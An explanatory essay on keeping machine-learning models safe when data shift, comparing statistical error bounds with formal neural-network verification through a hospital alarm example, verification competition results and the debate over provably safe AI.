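# Safe learning when the data change: what statistical guarantees can do where formal proofs are unavailable

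## What a safety guarantee says, and what changing data do to it

A machine-learning model is a program whose rules come from examples rather than from a programmer. Safe learning under changing data is the problem of keeping the model's harmful errors below an acceptable rate when the cases it is used on differ from those examples. For some software, engineers can use formal verification, which means proving that a mathematical model of the system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Where no such proof is available, they can still look for a statistical guarantee, which is a bound on an error or harm rate, derived from data, that holds with a stated probability if stated assumptions are true.

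In training, developers adjust a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit past examples with known outcomes. In testing, they run the finished model on other past examples, kept out of training, and count the errors. In deployment, people run it on new cases and act on its outputs, often long before anyone learns the true outcomes. A test result therefore describes past cases, and using it to guarantee anything about future cases requires some reason to think they will resemble the past ones.

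### A hospital alarm

A hypothetical hospital uses an alarm that computes a risk score for each inpatient from vital signs and laboratory values, and alerts the ward when the score passes a fixed threshold. An urgent case is a patient who turns out to need emergency treatment within the next 24 hours, and a miss is an urgent case without an alert. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of urgent cases. The hospital accepts a miss rate of at most 5%, which is its risk limit. When the hospital tested the alarm, the miss rate was 4%, one percentage point below the limit, but it may rise as patients and medical practice change.

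Real alarms can be much worse. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a University of Michigan test of an algorithm that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The algorithm missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases in almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

### How data change

Statisticians have exact terms for data that do not change. Cases are independent if knowing one of them gives no information about the next. They are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution, meaning the probability of every possible combination of values. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, if all the thermometers in a hospital share the same unknown error, their readings are linked, but the order of the readings carries no information.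 Data are stationary if their probability distribution stays the same over time. A series of hospital admissions for infection can be stationary over the years without being exchangeable, because infections cluster and the order therefore matters: an admission today makes another tomorrow more likely.

Hospital data seldom meet even the weakest of these conditions for long. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, a study of intensive-care records, describes the processes behind health data as generally nonstationary and lists clinical protocols, seasons and social behaviour among the causes. A shift is any difference between the data distribution on which developers built or tested a system and the distribution in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) lists biased sampling among the main causes, so a shift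 can be present from the first day of use, for example if the test sample left out patients who are hard to reach.

Write x for the inputs (the patient's readings) and y for the outcome (urgent or not). Their joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y),

where P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome y among patients with the readings x. The names of the main kinds of shift, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets them out, depend on which factor changes.

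Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night. In the hospital, a change in the mix of patients can be enough to raise the miss rate. Suppose that 90% of the urgent cases in the test were patients under 80, and the alarm missed 3% of them. The other 10% were older patients, and it missed 13% of them. The overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 13% = 4%. If the hospital opens a geriatric ward and the older group grows to 30% of urgent cases, the rate rises to 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 13% = 6%, although the alarm works as well as before within each age group. The rate exceeds the 5% limit once older patients make up more than 20% of urgent cases.

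Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(y), while patients with a given outcome look the same as before. In a hard winter, for example, the share of inpatients who become urgent might double from 5% to 10%. The alarm's miss rate would stay at 4%, because it is calculated only over urgent patients, whose readings have not changed. But the alarm would now miss four of every 1,000 inpatients instead of two. Developers may not know the new frequency in advance. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a design for a bedside warning system, gives a deterioration rate of about 4.4% per five-minute window in its Boston training data and proposes estimating the rate at the hospital of deployment from the first 500 patient-days there.

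Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x). If the wards begin to give every new patient a drug that lowers fever, a normal temperature no longer means that infection is unlikely, and the same readings now go with a higher risk. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call this concept shift, consider it the hardest of the three, which is plausible because P(y | x) is what the model learned. They also add a causal condition to the other two terms. They use "covariate shift" only where the inputs determine the outcome, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and "label shift" only where the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. The more recent works above drop this condition.

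Real changes rarely fit these categories. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm in April 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed both the mix of patients and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which caused false alarms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) thought that changes in both factors at once were rarer than changes in only one, and considered them impossible to solve. The Michigan case suggests that such changes may not be rare, at least in hospitals.

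The speed of change also matters, because gradual change is harder to notice. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports a sudden change, in which sepsis alarms went off much more often even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled elective surgery. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. One of them, like the invented alarm, estimates each inpatient's risk of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The probability that it gives a higher score to a patient who deteriorates than to one who does not was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 afterwards. Its calibration worsened sooner. The calibration slope, which is 1 when the estimated risks are neither too extreme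 nor too moderate, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. An alarm with a fixed threshold depends on such risk estimates, although these figures do not measure its miss rate.

Not every change in practice shifts the data. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) examined records from seven Toronto hospitals. They found a shift where one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests, but none where two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

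A system can also change its own data because its introduction changes what people do, as *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* points out. When an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the emergency never happens, the record shows an alert without an urgent case. A developer who retrains the model on such records may teach it that those readings are harmless. Lenders have a similar problem because applicants whom the old model rejected never receive a loan, so nobody finds out whether they would have repaid it. The people around the system adapt too. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists who came to rely on computer-aided reading of mammograms and became worse at detecting disease themselves.

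All of this can happen to a model that nobody changes. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the parameters, input definitions and alarm thresholds stayed the same throughout. A hospital that uses a fixed model is still running the one it tested, even though the cases change. If the model keeps learning, however, each update produces a new function from readings to scores, and last year's test result applies to a version that no longer runs. Updating can still be the better choice. In a simulation on the Toronto records, Subasri and colleagues retrained their model whenever a detector signalled a shift, and its predictions during the pandemic improved. But a guarantee for a learning system has to cover either each version separately or the procedure that produces the versions.

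### The five parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee must state a property, the cases and period it covers, the probability with which it holds, and the assumptions it rests on. Without these, nobody can check a claim such as "the alarm is safe". The choice of property alone can decide whether the guarantee is worth having. The Michigan hospital switched off its alarm because of false alerts. A limit on missed cases would not have protected against those, because an alarm can meet that limit by sounding for every patient.

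Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the statistical kind of guarantee in the form

P(err_D ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

Here D is the operational distribution, meaning the distribution of cases the system meets in use, err_D is the model's error rate on those cases, and ε and δ are small positive numbers. For the hospital alarm, the relevant error rate is the miss rate. With a risk limit of 5% and a confidence level of 95%, ε and δ both equal 0.05, although they measure unrelated things. ε limits the share of urgent patients the alarm may miss, while δ limits the risk that the test sample happened to be so favourable that the whole statement is wrong. Time and assumptions do not appear explicitly in the formula. Both enter through D, because a hospital can only test on cases it already has and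 must assume that these come from the same distribution as future cases.

The table compares a guarantee of this kind with one that a proof could give for the same alarm. The property to be proved is modest, and a solver (a program that searches for violations of a set of constraints) can determine whether it holds if the model is small enough.

| Part | Proof-type guarantee | Statistical guarantee |
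|---|---|---|
| Property | The model raises the alarm | The alarm misses at most 5% of urgent cases |
| Cases | Every possible input with an oxygen saturation below 85% and all other readings within stated ranges | Urgent cases from the population that supplied the test cases, taken together and not one by one |
| Time | Until someone changes the model or its threshold | As long as the patients and the practice of the test period persist |
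| Probability | No exceptions within the stated set | 95%, over the luck of the test sample |
| Assumptions | The mathematical model matches the running software, and the software receives the readings in the stated form | The test cases are independent draws from the population in use, their recorded outcomes are correct, and the model is the one that the hospital tested |

Changing data affect the two guarantees differently. No shift can make the proof false, because it covers every input in its set, however rare or common. But the proof doesn't establish how many urgent patients have a saturation below 85%, and if most of them arrive with higher readings, it covers only a minority. The statistical guarantee concerns the quantity that the hospital cares about, the share of urgent patients whom the alarm misses, but a shift can suddenly make it false. Bensalem and colleagues concede that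 the statistical guarantee is weaker, but defend it on the ground that uncertainty about the environment makes a deterministic guarantee, one that excludes failure altogether, unattainable in practice.

### What 95% confidence covers

A confidence level is the probability, over random draws of the sample, that a statistical procedure produces a correct statement. Suppose the hospital's test contained 2,000 urgent cases and the alarm missed 80 of them, or 4%. A standard calculation for independent cases gives an upper bound of about 4.8% on the true miss rate, at 95% confidence. If the hospital could repeat the test many times under the same conditions and compute a new bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate. In the remaining tests, the sample would happen to contain too many easy cases, and the bound would be too low. The 5% allows for this sampling error,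 which is the gap between a sample and its population.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time only "in valid applications", when the assumptions about how the data arose are correct. The remaining 5% does not allow for false assumptions. It was calculated on the premise that the assumptions are true, so if one is false, the calculation no longer applies.

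Comparing surveys with an outside benchmark can reveal errors that sampling luck doesn't explain. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 34 German surveys of adults aged 18 to 59 with the official COVID-19 vaccination rate. In 29 of them, the confidence interval excluded the official figure. If these were the customary 95% intervals, sampling luck alone would account for about two. Luck would also have scattered the errors in both directions, but 24 of those 29 surveys put the rate too high. The official figures may contain errors too, but something other than sample size was wrong. Random error and other errors need different remedies. According to *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to measuring vaccination in maternal, newborn and child health, the remedy for random error is a suitable sample size and design, while the error from an incomplete list of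 households depends on how many people the list omits and how much they differ from the rest.

The same holds for the alarm. If the hospital had tested it on 200,000 urgent cases and found 8,000 misses, the upper bound would have dropped from 4.8% to about 4.1%. If the geriatric ward then opens and the true miss rate climbs to 6%, both bounds are wrong, and the one from the larger test is further off. Testing more of last year's cases only makes the estimate of last year's miss rate more precise. Without some assumption about how this year's patients relate to last year's, a tested miss rate of 4% is compatible with any miss rate this year.

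## What formal verification can prove, and where it stops

A formal proof does not assume that future cases will resemble past ones, because it covers every input in a stated set. Computer programs can now find such proofs for some neural networks, the family of models that includes image classifiers and language models. These programs need a specification, an exact statement of the property the system must satisfy, and the proof establishes only that property.

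### How a program verifies a neural network

A neural network computes its output in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers fixed by training. It then adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

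The specification for a network consists of an input region, usually a range for every input, and a property that the output must have throughout that region. The verification program has to find either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which the output lacks the property. Many programs search for a counterexample first, because a single one disproves the property. If the search fails, they compute bounds on the values in each layer, from the inputs to the output, and check whether the bounds on the output are tight enough to prove the property.

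Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2).

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges from layer to layer. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, as does ReLU(x2). This gives an upper bound of 2 on their sum, which does not prove the property. No input produces a 2, because the first term reaches 1 only if x2 is 0, and the second only if x2 is 1. The bound is too loose because the method ignores that both terms depend on x2.

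Splitting the region into two cases solves the problem. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the first ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and y = (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1, which is at most 1. If x1 is smaller than x2, the first ReLU gives zero, and y = x2, which is also at most 1. Together the cases cover the whole region, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. The program has to carry formulas through the layers, because with ranges alone it would again add 1 and 1 in the first case and get an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the property.

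Formulas can also tighten the bounds without a split. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never lies above the straight line (z + 1)/2. If the program replaces the first ReLU with this line, it obtains

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5,

which is just enough. To prove a limit of 1.4, it would have to split after all. The leading programs combine the two techniques in a procedure called branch and bound: they compute linear bounds, split where these are too loose, and drop each case as soon as its bounds prove the property.

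Splitting neurons can produce too many cases to check. Each split can double the number of cases, so n neurons can give up to 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. In practice the number is usually far smaller, because many neurons keep the same sign throughout a small region and good bounds rule out many cases at once. But no known method avoids this growth for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verification programs, describes a set of test problems that shows why. The designer of these problems translated 3-SAT logic problems into small ReLU networks, so that a violating input exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and computer scientists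 have looked for such a method without success since the 1970s.

### What the best programs can do

Eleven teams entered 13 programs in the 2026 contest. Each problem, or instance, consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes. The organisers ran all programs on rented computers of equal cost. A program earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, scored nothing if it gave no answer, and lost 150 points for an incorrect answer. A guess therefore raised a program's expected score only if it had more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

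*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won, as it had the year before. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679. The main track had grown from 16 benchmarks (sets of related instances) to 24 within a year.

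The figure of 94% makes the state of the art look somewhat better than it is. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark, SafeNLP, which the two leading programs solved completely. Without it, the winner's share is 91%. The entrants also vote on which benchmarks go into the main track. The table gives the winner's results on six of them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
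|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (turn advice for aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| SafeNLP (sentence classifier) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs (image classifiers) | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| ViT (image classifiers, transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

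Verification of small networks has become faster. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision, have five inputs and 300 neurons each. When researchers first verified them, checking a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three programs can now settle each of the 186 benchmark instances within 116 seconds.

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, some of which allow a change in only one pixel, but only 123 of 200 for two transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU networks, which are harder to bound tightly. These transformers have only two or three layers, which makes the task easier, and each specification lets every colour value in the image change by at most 1/255 of its range. However,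 the benchmark excludes instances that a simple method could prove. Large language models are also transformers, but they have billions of parameters.

More time does not always help either. The designer of another benchmark first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% of the properties remained undecided overall, and 14% for one network, although the developers had trained all six networks with verification in mind.

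### How reliable a reported proof is

Verification programs, like other software, contain errors. By the organisers' count, eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one incorrect answer. The winner gave one, NeuralSAT in fourth place gave 94, and Agate in last place gave 955. Agate's developer partly blames a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

A false proof is harder to expose than a false counterexample, which anyone can test by running the network on it. A false proof goes unnoticed until somebody finds a valid counterexample, because the organisers don't know the right answer for most instances. The program ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than the winner, although it solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances. It received full marks because no rival could refute them. The proofs may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed most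 instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal faulty verifiers.

Some of the results that verification tools report are not meant as proofs. SobolBox reports that a property holds when sampling and optimisation have found no violation, and its developer concedes that such results are unsound. For large networks, NNV can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, as Kaulen and colleagues point out.

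Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits, so two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Until 2025 the organisers accepted counterexamples that were valid only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could then both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that violates the output property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but no longer refutes a rival's proof.

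Verifiers can still contradict each other. In a benchmark of 50 instances on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Because 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance has both a proof and a counterexample, and no tool lost points for it. Presumably it is one of these borderline cases. Engineers can avoid most such cases by proving slightly more than they need, for example that the alarm's score exceeds its threshold by a small margin. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked separately, so that users would have to trust only the checker.

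### What a change does to a proof

A proof still holds when some inputs become more or less common, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the region for which it was proved. Suppose the hospital has proved that its alarm sounds whenever the oxygen saturation is below 85% and the heart rate is between 30 and 200 beats per minute. If it starts admitting newborns, whose hearts can beat faster than 200 beats per minute, the proof will not apply to some of them. The hospital can at least detect this with a simple program that checks whether every reading is within its range before anyone relies on the alarm.

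This check is of little use for image classifiers. Their proofs typically cover tiny changes to one known image, and a new photograph practically never falls inside such a region. Developers therefore verify a large number of test images and report the share that passes, known as certified accuracy. One of the networks that Ladner and colleagues list classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly, and for 66% of the test images there is also a proof that it stays correct under every permitted change. Each proof is exact, but the 66% is a sample statistic. It applies to next year's images only if they resemble the test images, which is the statistical assumption that the proofs seemed to make unnecessary.

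A proof can cover a shift that someone has modelled in advance. In one of the contest's benchmarks, a generative network (one that produces images) distorts handwritten digits by slanting them, and the verifier must determine whether a classifier recognises every version within a stated range of distortion. The winner settled all 72 instances, 64 of them with a proof. These proofs hold however common slanted digits become, but they cover only distortions that the generative network can produce, so they may not cover a smudged digit.

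Worse problems arise if the right answer for the same readings changes. Suppose the hospital wanted fewer false alerts and proved that the alarm stays silent whenever all readings are in their normal ranges. If the wards then start giving every new patient a fever-reducing drug, some patients with a dangerous infection will have normal readings. The proof is still correct, but it now guarantees that the alarm misses these patients.

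Retraining changes the weights, and the old proof covers only the old ones. In the worked example, let the first term be ReLU(w·x1 − x2), where w was 1 when the engineers verified the network. The output is then the larger of w·x1 and x2. If retraining raises w to 1.2, the output can reach 1.2, which is still within the limit of 1.5. If it raises w to 1.6, the output can reach 1.6 and the property is false.

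Developers can run the verifier again after every update, which takes little computation for a network as small as ACAS Xu. They can also prove a property for a whole range of weights at once, in this example every w between 0 and 1.5, so that an update within the range needs no new proof. The latest version of NNV can analyse such changes in the weights. Verification is less certain to succeed for larger networks. The benchmark Relusplitter consists partly of networks that its designers rewrote to behave exactly as before but be harder to verify. The two leading programs solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved only 78%. An update can therefore leave a network as safe as it was but prevent the verifier from proving it, in which case developers have to rely on a statistical test of the new version.

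### Revising a model of the environment without losing the proof

For a robot or a car, a safety proof also needs a mathematical model of the environment, and that model may be wrong. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Nathan Fulton and André Platzer propose a way to revise the model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. A verification-preserving model update turns a model and its safety proof into a revised model with a new proof. Engineers can use such updates to prepare several alternative models before the system goes into use. While it runs, the system discards any model that contradicts its observations and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

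Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a road that may be dry or wet. It can decelerate at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so the car needs 25 metres to stop on the dry road and 50 on the wet one. As long as both models are possible, it has to stay at least 50 metres from an obstacle. If a touch of the brakes shows that the road is dry, the wet-road model can be discarded and the car can approach to within 25 metres.

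The guarantee holds only if one of the remaining models is correct. On ice, with a deceleration of 2, the car would need 100 metres to stop, so a distance of 50 would be unsafe even though each of its models has a valid proof. If it starts to rain after the car has discarded the wet-road model, the car has to restore that model, because an observation can rule out a model only while the observed conditions last. The method therefore assumes that the list contains a correct model at every moment, which is a weaker assumption than that one particular model is correct.

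### The dispute over proofs about AI in the world

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Examples from advocates of this approach include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computer chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

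David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), with Tegmark and Omohundro among them, set out a general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be probabilistic, for example

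P_M(harm) ≤ ε,

where M is the world model and ε the highest acceptable probability of harm. The formula resembles the guarantee for the hospital alarm, but the bound follows from M by calculation and not from a sample of cases. Sampling luck therefore plays no part in that step, and everything depends on whether M describes the world well enough.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply such a model. A proof concerns symbols, and someone must separately show that the symbols match the world. For instance, before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied formal verification to the landing software. They could rule out certain errors, but the proof did not cover the physical landing. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars use formal methods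 on parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence cannot harm people is harder still, because it would require a model of the sequence's effects on the human body. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The model would also need data on the body's starting state. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

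Defenders reply that they do not need the claim this objection targets. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens requires only a reliable comparison, not a simulation of the body. This is a fair answer and makes the proof feasible, but the property proved is weaker, because a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass.

Omohundro adds that engineers can prove things about a system without simulating it. His example is a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation m·d²x/dt² = −k·x, where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed, stays constant, so |x| can never exceed √(2E/k). Nobody has proposed a comparable law for a large neural network that interacts with people. Omohundro accepts that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems will probably be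 hard to predict. He would therefore design systems to be verifiable from the start and impose limits that hold whatever the AI does.

His other main example is bridge-building. Engineers have precise rules for safe bridges and know when these rules apply, and bridges rarely collapse. If they wrote the rules in a formal language such as Lean, a program could check a proof that an AI's bridge design follows them. This seems right and useful, but the proof would show only that the design obeys the rules. Confidence that bridges built by those rules stay up comes from experiments and long experience with materials and loads, which is statistical evidence. We have no such record for the effects of a new kind of AI, and the past is a better guide to future loads on a bridge than to the actions of an adversary who looks for whatever the rules have left out.

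The two sides also disagree about timing. Critics expect that AI powerful enough to remove these obstacles will arrive too late to protect anyone from powerful AI. Omohundro, writing in 2024, cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. The 2026 contest supports him in one respect. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second out of 13 with no incorrect answers. However, contestants are given the network and the specification, so the contest provides no evidence on whether AI can help as much with writing a correct world model.

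### The specification gap and the model gap

Two gaps can make a valid proof useless, and a faster verifier closes neither. The specification gap is the difference between the property proved and the behaviour people want. The model gap is the difference between the mathematical model in the proof and the real system and its surroundings.

The contest's benchmarks contain model gaps. In one, the task is to prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable. The winner proved this in 68 of 80 instances and found counterexamples in the other 12, but the drone's motion is itself represented by a neural network trained to approximate the physics. Another benchmark uses networks that look up database entries. The original design was a tree of several networks, which verifiers could not easily handle, so the designers trained one larger network to replace it. A proof about the larger network does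 not apply to the original tree.

SafeNLP shows both gaps for language. Some of its sentences are users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and a classifier should recognise this question however it is worded. The designers generated variants of each sentence, partly with a language model. A second language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers took the smallest box containing these lists. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. As the table shows, the classifier does so for 418 of the 1,080 boxes, and the other 662 contain a counterexample.

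Neither number translates directly into a statement about sentences. A user may find a wording whose numbers lie outside the box, so a proof does not cover every way of asking the question. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. If its developers update it, the same sentence can produce different numbers even though the classifier has not changed.

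The gaps are larger for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands or sending messages. Some rules for agents are easy to state exactly, such as a ban on changing files outside one folder. A small conventional program can check every action against such a rule, and a proof about that program stays valid even if developers retrain the language model. But a rule against misleading messages can't be checked this way, because there is no formula for what makes a message misleading.

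Exact rules can also fail to cover a harm, even when only software is involved. An agent might send a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database server and trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, a specification would have to describe how every server the agent can reach responds to every sequence of requests. Omohundro proposes that infrastructure should refuse any action unless the AI supplies a proof that it obeys the rules. This would remove the need to trust the AI, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but it would not prevent harm that the rules don't cover.

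The hospital has a specification gap too. It wants the alarm to miss few cases, but it can prove only how the alarm responds to given readings, and those readings do not determine which patients will need emergency treatment. The hospital therefore has to use statistics to assess whether the alarm meets its 5% limit.

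## Choosing an assumption about how the data change

To meet its 5% limit for future patients, the hospital needs an assumption that links them to the patients in its test. It can choose from several, which differ in how much they let the hospital conclude and how likely they are to be false.

### Why past data alone cannot bound future errors

Without an assumption about how patients change, a method that computes a 95% confidence upper bound on next year's miss rate from past records will usually produce a useless bound. The same past records could precede either of two futures. In one, next year's patients resemble last year's, and the alarm misses 4% of the urgent cases. In the other, a new disease with normal-looking readings causes all the emergencies, and the alarm misses every one. To be right with 95% probability in the second future, the method must produce a bound of 100% at least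 95% of the time. Because it works from the same records in the first future, it produces that bound just as often there.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about systems that take a series of decisions. If the environment can change arbitrarily, future performance can lie anywhere between the best and the worst possible outcome, however much data the developers have collected.

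In practice the hospital knows a little more, because it sees this year's readings before it learns the outcomes. Learning from old cases with outcomes and new cases without them is called domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for it. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

err_new ≤ err_old + ½·d + λ,

where err_old and err_new are a classifier's error rates on old and new cases. To obtain d, take any two classifiers of the type in use and compare how often they disagree on old cases and on new ones; d is twice the largest difference between these frequencies. λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single classifier of this type achieves. The hospital can estimate d from readings alone. But λ depends on the outcomes of the new patients, which are exactly what it lacks.

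*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift, the assumption that the same readings still carry the same risk, cannot replace λ. A version of the paper's construction uses one blood value, recorded to two decimals. The old values all end in an odd digit and the new values all end in an even one. None of the old patients was urgent. The old and new values lie so close together that a rule with a single threshold cannot separate them, so d is almost zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no value occurs in both groups and so none can have changed its risk. Yet the new patients may all be urgent or all be non-urgent, and the available data are identical either way. Whatever rule the learner picks, its error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

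Real digits do not behave like this, but a record with dozens of readings practically never recurs exactly, so assuming covariate shift constrains very little unless similar readings also carry similar risks. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under strong additional assumptions, the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), those assumptions are that d is zero and that some classifier of the chosen type makes no errors on the new cases. Most of the extra cases do not need recorded outcomes, which makes them cheaper to collect.

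Developers often respond to a shift by reweighting, which means counting an old case more heavily if cases like it have become more common. This works for the geriatric ward because the hospital has already seen many urgent patients in both age groups. But reweighting can also make a rule worse, as an example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues shows. In their example, a rule must treat every case below some threshold as urgent. The old cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are urgent except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The best threshold is 0.7, which gets only the top 10% wrong. If all the new cases lie above 0.9, reweighting moves the threshold to 1. This cuts the error rate from 100% to zero if cases above 0.9 are still urgent, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have become harmless. The hospital needs outcomes from new patients to tell which has happened.

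More elaborate techniques have the same limitation. For instance, in domain-adversarial learning, a network learns features that predict the outcome but can't be used to tell whether a case is old or new. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs an example in which such features exist and the error on old cases is small, but the method still fails on new cases. More generally, making the inputs look alike cannot supply labels where the old data contained no information (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

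### Measuring how fast models age

Past data can at least show how fast things have changed so far. In a back-test, developers train a model on early data and test it on later periods, as if they had deployed it at the time.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how models' errors changed after deployment. They used 32 data series: flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They combined each series with four standard types of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and simulated 20,000 deployments. For each deployment, they picked a random date t, trained the model on the year before it, and measured the model's mean squared error (MSE) after a random delay T. The ratio MSE(t + T)/MSE(t) starts near 1 and rises if the model gets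 worse.

Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and series. Some models deteriorated gradually. One neural network predicted accurately for a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed, but the spread of errors widened, so the worst predictions became much worse.

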